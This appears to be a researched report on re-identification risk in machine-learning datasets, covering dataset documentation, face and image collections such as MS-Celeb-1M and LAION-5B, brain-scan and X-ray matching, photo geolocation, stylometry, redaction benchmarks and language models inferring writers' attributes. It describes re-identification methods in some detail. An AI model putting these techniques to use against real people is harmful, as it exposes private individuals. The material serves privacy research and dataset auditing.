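Popular datasets were much better documented, and the 30.9% of datasets that had a card accounted for 95% of all downloads. But a rarely downloaded dataset can still expose someone in it if one of its few users knows that person.

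The template has a field called "Personal and Sensitive Information". According to Yang and colleagues' summary, creators should use it to state whether the dataset contains "other data that might be considered sensitive", such as data on ethnic origin, health or finances. The word "other" suggests that the full instructions cover more than this. The field combines personal and sensitive information, which the datasheet treats separately. The creator of a film-review dataset could truthfully write in this field that the data includes no health or financial records, and a reader who wanted to know whether anyone was identifiable might take that to mean that no one was.

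Yang and colleagues also measured how fully creators used the template. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had text in all five main sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Of the template's 17 fields, 14 had completion rates above 50%. The researchers used software to find the template's headings and check for any content beneath them. This check cannot distinguish a careful assessment from a line copied from another card, so a high completion rate for the privacy field would be weak evidence that its answers were right.

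Section length gives a better idea of what creators cared about. On the 100 most popular dataset cards, about 70% of the words described the dataset in general and its structure, while 2.1% were in the section on social impact, biases and limitations. Creators also gave little attention to the section on how they made the dataset, which includes the privacy field, whether the dataset was popular or not.

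In a smaller test, five people rated 150 randomly chosen cards on seven aspects. The average score for the description of preprocessing was 1.21 out of 5. Creators would normally remove names during preprocessing, so readers probably could not have learned from a typical card how this was done. Privacy was not among the seven aspects, and the scores do not measure how often privacy statements were accurate.

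These figures cover only an early part of the site's collection, because the number of datasets was doubling every 18 weeks at the time. Creators' habits may have improved since then, but filling in more fields would not by itself make their answers on identification complete. Even the film-review datasheet, which came from the people who designed the form, gave an incomplete answer to that question.

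### "No personal data"

Creators tend to describe privacy in a few standard ways, and each statement is evidence of something different. The claim that a dataset contains "no personal data" is the broadest and the hardest to support. It may be obviously true of a table of rainfall measurements, but for text it often means only that the creators did not set out to collect facts about people, or that no column contains names.

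In the film-review datasheet, Gebru and colleagues answered that the dataset contains no sensitive data apart from names and e-mail addresses. They explain that everything in the datasheet comes from existing papers, web pages and documentation files. Apparently nobody had read the 2,000 reviews to see whether any writer mentioned an illness, a religion or a political opinion, as film reviewers sometimes do. They answered "unknown" to the question about confidential data, and that answer would have been more accurate here too.

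A claim like this becomes useful when the creators say how they checked it. For example, if two people read a random sample of 300 reviews and found no mention of health, readers can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the reviews mention it. (If 1% did, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.) But in a dataset of 50,000 reviews, almost 500 could still mention it.

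### "Identifiers removed"

Netflix made this claim about its film ratings, and Pang and Lee's dataset has a version of it. The claim describes a step in preparing the data. If it is accurate, a reader won't find a name just by opening the file, which protects people from casual curiosity and accidental discovery. Users can also infer that the creators gave privacy some thought.

A creator's statement that identifiers were removed does not establish that the removal was complete. Software that finds 99% of the names in a collection with 10,000 of them leaves 100 behind, and deleting the other 9,900 does not protect the people whose names remain. Even removing every name leaves the indirect identifiers. In the film reviews, file numbers also connected the cleaned text to signed originals. To judge the claim, a reader has to know which identifiers the creators removed, how they removed them,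 and whether anything in the release still points to the source.

### "Already public"

This statement establishes where the data came from. It can also be a fair argument that the dataset does little harm, since it may add little to the exposure of someone who signed a film review and posted it publicly. But as an answer to the question about identification, it is close to a yes, because if the original is public and signed, anyone who finds it knows who wrote it.

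The argument about harm is weaker when the dataset adds something to its sources. Labeled Faces in the Wild collected scattered news photographs into a file for comparing faces, and other datasets label people's words without showing those people the labels. The argument can also stop applying if a writer deletes a post or a website closes, as IMDb's archive did, while copies of the dataset continue to circulate. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the film reviewers "presumably knew that their posts would be public", but acknowledged that nobody had told them about this use.

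### "Participants consented"

Consent does not make a person harder to identify. It may well justify publishing data in which people are identifiable, if they understood what would happen and agreed to it. Someone can consent to an interview without expecting strangers to read the transcript, which is a good reason for the datasheet to include a question about the exact wording of the consent.

If a consent form promised that the published data would be anonymous, participants' consent depended on that promise, so the creators cannot use it to excuse a dataset in which people are identifiable. The datasheet also includes a question about how participants can withdraw, but once others have downloaded a public dataset, withdrawal may affect only future copies.

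Consent also covers only the people who gave it. The reviewer in Port Ellery could agree to the publication of her own words and details of her illness, but she could not agree on behalf of the waiter with the swallow tattoo or the two diners in her photo. A datasheet could truthfully report her consent without mentioning the other three.

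## Images of people in training datasets, 2019 to 2026

Friends could recognise the two diners in the Port Ellery photo by their faces, but a picture can identify people in other ways. It may contain readable text, such as a name badge or the address on a parcel. The view through a window can show where someone was, and a tattoo or an unusual coat may be enough for anyone who knows the wearer to recognise them. An image file may also contain *Exif metadata*, which can include the time, the coordinates and the camera owner's name.

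An image in a training dataset often comes with a caption and the web address where the dataset's creators found it. The address may contain a person's name or lead to a page that does. Creators who try to protect the people pictured mostly blur faces, which leaves all other identifying information in place.

### Face datasets and their withdrawal

Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. To identify a stranger, the software compares the stranger's list with the lists for a gallery of known faces and returns the closest match. Developers train the software on many pictures of each person, so a dataset made for this purpose has to record which pictures show the same person.

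MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers published in 2016, was the largest public dataset of this kind. According to Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021), it contained about 10 million web images of nearly 100,000 people, along with a list of a million names for which other researchers could collect pictures. The dataset labelled people with codes from a public Google database. Anyone could use the database to find the name for a code, so the codes were direct identifiers. Many of the "celebrities" were people whose work required an online presence, including 798 journalists. The list of names also included Edward Felten, who, together with Narayanan, had argued that de-identification does not work.

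Microsoft closed the website for its MS Celeb dataset in spring 2019, after Harvey's research and an investigation by the Financial Times. According to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*, nobody had asked the people in the pictures for consent. Microsoft told the newspaper that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". Other people kept sharing copies of the dataset. By June, Stanford had withdrawn a dataset called Brainwash, and Duke University had withdrawn one that, according to *Duke MTMC Dataset*, contained over 14 hours of surveillance video from its campus.

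People in a dataset can be identifiable even when it leaves out their names. The face dataset MegaFace held 4.7 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, showing about 672,000 people, most of them private individuals. It did not name them, but *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) cites a New York Times investigation which found that account information attached to the pictures made it trivial to identify people.

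Dulhanty and Wong also tested whether software recognises people more easily if it was trained on their pictures. They took a system trained on MS-Celeb-1M and gave it 50 pictures each of 1,000 people from that dataset and 1,000 people who were not in it. The system had to pick out each person from a gallery with a million other faces, and it ranked the right person first 79.7% of the time for people in the training data and 75.7% for the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how famous they were, so the training may not explain the whole gap. Staying out of the training data gave people little protection, because someone with a named picture of them could still have used the system to recognise them about three times in four.

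### Bystanders in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million web images, sorted by what they show, that helped start the current era of AI. Its most widely used part has 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in images from other categories, for example walking a dog or sitting on a chair.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, tried to identify some of these people using reverse image search, in which a user uploads a picture and the search engine finds matching pictures online. Categories such as "bikini" included beach photos taken without the subject's consent. Prabhu and Birhane report that they could easily match people in such photos, mostly women, to real identities, among them teachers, doctors and professors. To avoid drawing attention to the victims, they did not publish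 how many people they had identified or which images they had used, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Their finding is still enough to answer yes to the datasheet's question about identifying individuals.

Prabhu and Birhane also reject a common defence of such datasets, that the photos had Creative Commons licences permitting reuse. These licences cover copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and do not give the consent of the person in the picture. Creative Commons has said that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy. Prabhu and Birhane's findings also covered offensive labels, and after the press reported the findings, the creators of another collection, Tiny Images, withdrew it. About 23% of its 79 million images showed people.

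### What blurring costs and what it leaves

Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, examined whether creators could hide the faces without making the dataset less useful. They ran Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, on all 1,431,093 images in the 1,000 categories. Workers on Mechanical Turk then corrected the boxes it had drawn around faces. The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the images.

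To check the boxes, two graduate students inspected images from categories where mistakes were likely. In 500 images from the ten categories with the most faces, the software had missed 43 faces, and the workers' corrections reduced this to 19.

The researchers then trained 15 models on the original images, on images with blurred faces and on images with a grey patch over each face. The averages hardly differed:

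| Faces | First guess correct | Correct answer among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 70.0% | 89.1% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 88.6% |
| Covered | 69.1% | 88.4% |

The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. For harmonicas and masks, the share of images for which the model's top five guesses included the correct answer fell by almost nine percentage points. But models first trained on blurred images did about as well as those first trained on unblurred images when the researchers adapted them to new tasks, including finding people in pictures. Usefulness is therefore not a strong reason to leave faces visible in a dataset about objects.

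Blurring a face removes only some of the information in it, whereas covering it with a grey patch removes all of it. Both leave the person's height, clothes and surroundings visible, along with any text in the picture. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people and software identified individuals from such cues, and warn that blurring does not guarantee privacy. A reverse image search using the unblurred parts might also find the original photo if it is still online.

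### Named children in LAION-5B

ImageNet was small enough for people to check the faces. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, has 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image and its online caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children through the dataset. One showed a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The photo's caption and embedded information gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described 190 more photos, including one of two boys aged three and four in front of a mural. Its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. The organisation could find no information about the boys elsewhere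 online.

By September the count had reached 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children. Human Rights Watch had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. The count can't be scaled up to the full dataset, because investigators looking for children probably didn't choose entries at random. But such a small search very probably missed some identifiable children.

### The audit of CommonPool

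An audit of a similar collection, DataComp CommonPool, used a random sample and so allows better estimates. Researchers released CommonPool in 2023 with 12.8 billion links and captions, gathered from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. Its datasheet warned that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", including identifying information. Most documentation discloses less, but the datasheet did not specify the kind or amount of sensitive data.

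Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded the smallest official version, which contains 12.8 million entries, a random 0.1% of the collection. One program read any text inside the images, and a second flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Many of the flags were wrong, so the researchers checked the images by eye before counting anything. The software would also have missed many cases, particularly in languages other than English, so the counts are minimums.

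Researchers found images of credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US Social Security numbers and birth certificates. One photo showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. In 142 entries, someone's full name appeared with their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and all but three of these entries also showed a face. Some of these people were celebrities or had spoken to a journalist, so the information was not always secret.

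Hong and colleagues made their most careful count for résumés. A keyword search of their sample, a thousandth of the collection, found 3,770 possible résumés, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Only 805 were legible and did not look fake. For each of these, the researchers searched for a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as a job title or graduation year. They confirmed 168, which suggests that the whole collection contains about 168,000 such résumés, or between 136,000 and 200,000 allowing for sampling error. Some résumés disclosed a disability or a criminal record, and others named people other than the applicant, such as referees and children.

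Some image files also revealed locations. About 102,000 files in the sample had an entry in the GPS field, and 28.6% of the 5,000 checked more closely held precise coordinates. If that share applies generally, about 29,000 images in the sample and 29 million in the whole collection record exactly where they were taken. Roughly 6% of the files with coordinates also contained a full name.

### The faces that the software missed

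CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by running a free face detector, SCRFD, on every image. The standard download program blurs the faces SCRFD detected. In the creators' own test, SCRFD missed 9.5% of faces, compared with 6.2% for Rekognition.

To see how many faces remained visible, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and looked for those in which it found a face and SCRFD found none. There were 1,445. When the researchers inspected them, 854 showed real human faces, and the rest showed drawings or no face at all. The estimate for the full collection is

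854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

Allowing for sampling error, the range is 100 to 119 million. The 854 images are about 5% of the images in which Rekognition found a face.

Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels, or 20 by 20. Many of the people would therefore be hard to recognise by their faces alone, so describing the result as 100 million identifiable people would be misleading. However, 52 of the 854 images came with a name in the picture or caption, which corresponds to nearly 7 million images in the whole collection. The estimate leaves out images in which SCRFD found some faces but missed others, and faces that both programs missed.

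Human checking worked fairly well for ImageNet, but it is not practical for a dataset as large as CommonPool. Checking one image per second without a break would take about 400 years. Users can also turn the blurring off when they download the images. The dataset includes the position of every face that SCRFD found, so anyone can use these positions to cut the faces out and collect them.

### "Not hosting any of these images"

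LAION-5B and CommonPool contain no image files. Users download a table of links, and a program fetches each picture from the website that holds it. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images" and that the website was responsible. LAION similarly told Human Rights Watch that families should remove the children's photos from the public internet.

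The reply is partly right, because removing a photo from its website stops later users of the table from downloading it there. By April 2025, two years after CommonPool's release, 21.4% of the links in the audit no longer worked. A dataset that contained the files would have kept those pictures available.

But LAION's table contains captions as well as links, and the names of the two boys in Perth and of their preschool were in the caption. Deleting the photo would not delete the caption or any copies already downloaded. The same image may also be on other websites. Hong and colleagues traced one document containing a person's Social Security number to a social media account in that person's name, but CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site.

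Some of the pages were not fully public, either. One photo of Australian teenagers came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of search results. About 0.4% of CommonPool's links, or some 50 million, lead to a single website that now requires a login. Nobody knows whether it required one when the dataset's creators collected the links. Human Rights Watch also found that many of the children's photos did not seem to appear in online searches, which means few strangers would have come across them. LAION once offered a tool for searching its dataset by text. It argued that people could use the tool to find and report their own pictures, but strangers could have used it to find those pictures too.

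LAION eventually acted on the reports. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirms that a new version of the dataset left out the photos the organization had identified. This helped only the children investigators had happened to find. The reply about hosting may matter when deciding who should remove a picture, but it does not answer the datasheet's question, because a link and a caption can identify a child whether or not the image is in the same file.

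### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Medical images usually reach researchers without a caption or a web address. Each file has a header containing details such as the patient's name, and hospitals delete any that identify the patient before sharing the file. The image itself may still show identifying features. A brain scan, for example, normally includes the skin and bone at the front of the head, and software can rebuild the face from them.

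*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment with 84 volunteers. Researchers built a three-dimensional face from each volunteer's brain scan, made ten pictures of it from different angles and trained Microsoft's face-recognition service on them. When given ordinary photographs of the volunteers, the service ranked the right scan first for 70 of the 84 (83%). In a 2021 test with 157 people and newer software, the figure was 97%.

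Microsoft has since restricted access to the service, but free software can do some of the same work. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) used free software to correctly match 58–59% of 182 participants.

Many researchers therefore remove the face from a scan, or "deface" it, before publishing it. In the 2021 test, three common defacing tools reduced the match rate to between 3% and 10%. But filling in the missing areas with an average face, which an attacker could also do, raised the rate to between 28% and 38%.

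Jwa and colleagues object that these rates come from groups much smaller than the population an attacker would have to search. They simulated larger groups, using random numbers in place of faces and adding enough noise to reproduce the results for one defacing tool at 157 people. The larger groups correspond to parts of the population of Pittsburgh:

| People to choose from | Face removed | Average face filled in |
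|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 (Black women aged 25–29) | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 (all women aged 25–29) | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 (all adults aged 20–49) | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The objection is a good one if a stranger has a scan and wants to know whose it is. But as with the divorced teacher, someone who has a person's photo and knows that they took part need only search the scans in the dataset. For a small study, the first row is then the best guide. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* likewise notes that matching a known person to a set of scans is notably easier than finding one scan's owner among everyone in the world. The simulation also covers only scans without faces, so it doesn't support publishing intact ones.

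Defaced scans can still be useful for research. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* reports that a large Alzheimer's study tested four defacing tools on 183 scans and found that they had little effect on its brain measurements. The study then adopted one of the tools.

Chest X-rays of the same person can also be linked, even though they show no face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a model on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model correctly classified 95.55% of X-ray pairs as coming from the same person or from different people.

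This does not identify anyone by name unless an attacker already has an X-ray from a known person. Even a small error rate also produces many false matches in a large collection. If the model wrongly matched 4% of pairs from different people, comparing one named X-ray with a single image from each of the other patients would produce over 1,200 false matches. The attacker would do better to rank all the images by similarity and look at the closest. A clinic or insurer with its own named X-rays could try this, and a successful match would reveal any diagnoses that the dataset lists for the patient. Nothing equivalent to defacing is possible for these X-rays, because doctors need to see the same ribs and lungs that distinguish one patient from another.

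### Working out where someone took a photo

Removing GPS coordinates from an image file may not hide the location either. *Vision-language models*, which take both images and text as input, can often infer it from signs, buildings or plants, even without specific training for this task. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, found that such models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. *GeoShield* (2025) cites another study in which OpenAI's model o3 located users to street level in 60% of cases. Both results come from models available by mid-2025, and newer ones are probably better.

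Captions can help the models considerably. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested models on Korean street views with no caption, an ordinary caption or a revealing one. The type of input affected accuracy more than the size or design of the model. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack in which a person supplies contextual clues to improve the model's guess. A dataset creator who checks pictures and captions separately could therefore miss a location that the two reveal together.

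Accuracy figures are hard to compare unless researchers say how close a location guess must be to count as correct. *VeilLens* (2026), which proposes a way to protect photos, uses five limits on the distance between the guess and the true location: 0.5 km for a block, 1 km for a street, 5 km for a neighbourhood, 10 km for a city and 100 km for a region. It counts any guess within 10 km as a privacy failure.

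A location is an indirect identifier, so the risk depends on how many people it could match. A ten-kilometre radius around a point in central London includes millions of people, while a half-kilometre radius around a farmhouse may include only one family. For the diners in Port Ellery, a guess accurate to within a kilometre might narrow the location to a few restaurants.

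## Authors of text and the annotators who label it, 2012 to 2025

Blurring can hide a face and leave most of a picture useful, but text has no single part equivalent to a face. Even after a publisher deletes every name, a reader may be able to identify an author by searching for the exact words, comparing the style with signed writing, or combining facts in the text.

### Searching for a sentence

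Anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine to find where it was published, and this works because people rarely write the same sentence twice. If someone guessing a text word by word has, on average, a one in fifty chance of getting the next word right, a given eight-word phrase has a probability of 1/50^8, or about one in 39 trillion. Unless it is a quotation or stock phrase, it will probably appear in only one place. For example, "The waiter with the swallow tattoo was rude" has eight words and contains no names, so it would still be searchable after a publisher deleted names from the dataset.

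In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) built a collection of court judgments for testing redaction software. They told their annotators to assume that an attacker knows anything on the web, but had to exclude the judgments themselves. The court publishes them online, so a few phrases are enough to find the original and the applicant's name.

Dataset creators often make the same exception without mentioning it. If they delete the names from forum posts and call the result anonymous, they are assuming that nobody will look up the originals, which may still be online with names attached, as the film reviews were. Interview transcripts are safer from such searches if nobody has published the same words elsewhere. Rewording a text prevents an exact match but keeps the facts and perhaps some of the style.

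### Matching writing style

*Stylometry*, the measurement of writing style, took its modern form in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace worked out which of two main candidates had written the disputed Federalist Papers, essays in support of the US Constitution. Half a century later, methods that relied only on style could distinguish about 300 authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) raised the number to 100,000 in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*.

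Narayanan's blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) explains the principle with the words "since" and "because". People use them in different proportions, so the ratio is slight evidence of who wrote a text, usually less than one bit. One bit halves the number of candidates, and picking one author out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. A few dozen such clues would be enough if they were independent, but they overlap, so the researchers measured about 1,200, including the frequency of capitalised words, the number of words that occur only once and the grammatical structure of sentences. They left out words that reveal the topic so that the software could not match two blogs just because both were about cooking.

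In the main test, the researchers removed three posts from a blog and had the software rank all 100,000 blogs as the possible source. It ranked the right one first 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing, and placed it among the top 20 in 35% of cases. A person could then check those 20 blogs for clues such as topic or location. When the researchers had 40 to 50 signed posts by an author instead of the average 20, the first guess was right 30–35% of the time.

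They also let the software abstain when its confidence was low, measured partly by something similar to the gap between the two best candidates' scores in the Netflix attack. If it always gave a name, it would identify 20,000 of the 100,000 authors correctly and 80,000 wrongly. Abstaining would reduce the wrong names to fewer than 2,500 and still identify about 10,000 authors correctly. An attacker who can wait for a confident match is therefore much more dangerous than one would expect from the 20% accuracy, at least to authors with the most distinctive styles.

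A harder test used about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, which the researchers found through public Google profiles. Here the software had to match one blog to the other, although the author might write about politics in one and food in the other:

| Test | First guess right | Precision with abstention | Authors found with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three posts to their own blog | 20% | Over 80% | 10% |
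| One blog to the author's other blog | About 12% | Over 50% | About 6% |

The second row is the better guide for a dataset creator, because a reviewer's signed writing is likely to be a different kind of text from the reviews. Both rows are still optimistic estimates of an attacker's success, because the right blog was always among the candidates and a whole blog gives the software far more text than one restaurant review. A match also leads only to a blog, which may not carry its author's name.

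Researchers later extended the method to shorter texts, such as the tweets in *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014), and then to language models. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system in which software measures stylistic features and a language model uses the measurements to judge whether two texts have the same author. Older methods usually needed a model trained on samples of the candidates' writing, but this one needs no extra training, so it takes less skill to use. Some newer agents also search the web to find the author's name, as in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

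Narayanan wrote that changing one's style by hand seemed to be enough to defeat the 2012 software. This may help a careful whistleblower, but people whose old posts end up in a dataset had no reason to disguise them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) would have the publisher act instead of the writer, by releasing artificial text in place of the originals.

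### What redaction software finds

Automatic redaction software usually combines fixed patterns with *named-entity recognition*. The patterns catch items with a regular form, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on sentences in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. The model predicts which words in a new text belong to such a name. The software replaces whatever it finds with asterisks or a label.

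The Port Ellery review might then begin: "Birthday dinner at [ORGANISATION] again, my third since I came to [PLACE] to run the dialysis unit." The software leaves "run the dialysis unit" in place because nothing in it looks like a name or a number. The phrase is revealing only because few people do that job, which the software cannot detect from the sentence.

Masking the town helps, since a country might have 500 people who run dialysis units. But the date field still contains 14 March, probably her birthday, and the third birthday dinner suggests roughly when she moved. If birthdays fall evenly through the year and a tenth of the managers started in the same year as she did, the chance that none of the other 499 matches her on both facts is (1 − 1/3,650)^499, or about 87%. A stranger would struggle to find 500 managers' birthdays, but someone who already suspected her would need to find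 only hers.

The Text Anonymization Benchmark measures how well software handles such details. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo spent about 800 hours on 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Each judgment came with the name of one person to protect, and the students marked all the personal information and decided what to mask. They classed 4% of the 155,006 marked passages as direct identifiers and 63% as indirect identifiers, and left the rest readable. For a doctor who had lost his post at a laboratory in Derby, they masked his name, birth year, employer, speciality, laboratory and town, and left only the word "Director" from his job title.

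Pilán and colleagues count an identifier as hidden only if the software masks every mention of it. A program that masks a name three times out of four gets no credit, because a reader needs to see it only once. They also score direct and indirect identifiers separately. These are the results on the judgments they had set aside for testing:

| Software | Direct identifiers hidden | Indirect identifiers hidden | Share of masked words that needed masking |
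|---|---|---|---|
| General name recogniser | 94% | 87% | 44% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's privacy tool | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| Model trained on the students' decisions | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Presidio did badly on direct identifiers because it missed every court case number, which anyone can use to look up an applicant. The general recogniser happened to catch these numbers because it masked most long numbers, but more than half of the words it masked did not need masking.

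The model trained on the students' decisions was clearly the best, and it did nearly as well on Wikipedia biographies. But in a judgment with 40 indirect identifiers, it would miss about three. Job titles, personal descriptions and miscellaneous details were among the hardest for it to catch because they can take many forms. One error listed in the paper concerns a "deputy director in charge of credit cards".

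The scores measure agreement with the students, not whether anyone could identify the applicant. The students chose the same category for only about two-thirds of the passages. Some of these differences are harmless, because masking either a job or a town may be enough. But a creator who reports only that a tool removes 92% of identifiers tells readers little about how many people remain identifiable.

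### Inferring what the writer did not say

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how often language models could infer details that Reddit posts don't state, such as the writer's location. In an example modelled on real posts, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". The post names no place, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, identified the hook turn as a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

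For the 2023 paper "Beyond Memorization", researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, choosing forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status where they could infer them. They then gave each profile's comments to nine models and compared the answers with the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly certain about. GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% with one of its first three. Its accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income, and was 86% for location. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times as fast.

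The 85.5% is GPT-4's accuracy on the attributes that the researchers had labeled confidently, not the chance of inferring any fact about any Reddit user. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and only a quarter had confident labels. GPT-4 therefore gave the expected answer for about 22% of the 4,160, and nobody could check its inferences where there was no confident label. The labels were also the researchers' own conclusions, which the writers had not confirmed. On the other hand, the researchers had seen the names of the forums and could search the web, while the models had only the comments. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and today's models are much more capable.

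Redaction gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool from Microsoft had masked every location it detected, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right. For the facts easiest for a human to find, masking cut its accuracy from 85% to 44%. For the hardest, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages match nine and eight correct answers out of 13, so the drop may be a single answer.

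*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that people can make the same inferences, so language models only speed them up. This is true, but how many people are worth investigating depends on speed and cost. Reporters traced one AOL user by reading her searches, while a company with a language model could profile everyone in a file of search records.

A profile alone usually does not identify a person. Golle found that birth year, sex and ZIP code together were unique for only 0.2% of Americans, and the models usually inferred a location coarser than a ZIP code. Identification becomes likely when the profile also includes a rare occupation, or when the attacker has a short list of suspects.

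### Rewriting instead of masking

The same researchers then used language models to protect writers. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model try to infer the writer's attributes and explain its reasoning. A second model rewrote the passages that had revealed those attributes, and the first model then repeated the test on the new version. The cycle ended when the first model could infer nothing more or after a set number of rounds.

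This approach can catch clues that must be masked together. If someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, masking only one age protects nothing, because a reader can work it out from the other. The guessing model would still infer the masked age, which would prompt another revision.

On 426 of the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original text, 66.3% after redaction with Microsoft's tool and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Compared with redaction, rewriting reduced accuracy most for precise locations. GPT-4's accuracy on cities was 24.6% after redaction and 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting, while its accuracy on countries was 59.2% and 46.1%. Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, a model might guess that someone discussing lipstick is a woman. Such a guess is closer to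 the EDPB's example of guessing a favourite colour than to a disclosure.

Participants in a 50-person study also found the rewritten text much easier to read than text full of asterisks. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment, so three rounds for 50,000 reviews would cost less than $5,250.

The main results depend on GPT-4 both to rewrite the text and to carry out the final attack. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable attacker, or one with background knowledge, might still succeed. They did not test whether rewriting prevents people from being identified by their writing style. A rewritten review is also no longer quite what its author wrote, which matters if the dataset is for studying how people write or for training software to recognise writing style.

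### The codes of Mechanical Turk workers

The people who label a dataset may be easier to identify than the people who wrote it. In 2013, Rob Miller of MIT and other researchers traced Mechanical Turk codes to Amazon profiles, after Miller had come across his own profile with his full name. According to The Verge's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers not as anonymous as they think*, the team estimated that half of the 500,000 workers had public profiles and that about 30% showed a first and last name. It is unclear whether this means 30% of workers or 30% of profiles. In a dataset with 200 annotators, a reader could expect to find about 60 full names in the first case and 30 in the second.

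In a survey of about 1,000 workers, 80% were unsure whether the people posting jobs could see their real names or thought they could not. In *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, Lease (2013) advised researchers not to post the codes online, adding that some workers had explicitly asked them not to. UT Austin News reported that Amazon's staff told Lease the company was unlikely to break the link and would probably try to educate workers instead.

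It is uncertain how often a search still works. The blogger psadil, in *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, searched for his own code and found nothing, but he had been a worker for only a short time. Iowa State University's 2020 guidance still describes the code as linked to a worker's profile, reviews and purchases. Old datasets that contain the codes remain a risk whether or not a search still works.

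Creators can avoid the problem by replacing each code with a random one before publication. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a service that puts substitute codes in the files researchers download. The substitutes should differ between datasets, because otherwise readers could combine what a worker revealed in each. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work*, cite an experiment on another platform, CrowdFlower, which showed that a series of surveys can gradually uncover workers' identities. One survey might ask for a birth date and another for a postcode, and neither would look intrusive by itself. In their own survey of 435 Mechanical Turk workers, some reported profiling, phishing and stalking.

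### The case for publishing each annotator's labels

Dataset creators could avoid most of these risks by publishing no information about individual annotators. Many already publish none, because they have several people label each text and keep only the majority's answer.

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) argue that replacing individual annotators' labels with the majority label can hide real differences of opinion. They measured how well individual labels matched the majority's in three datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the task was to recognise disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a dataset about positive and negative language, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This difference was small but statistically significant, while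 differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

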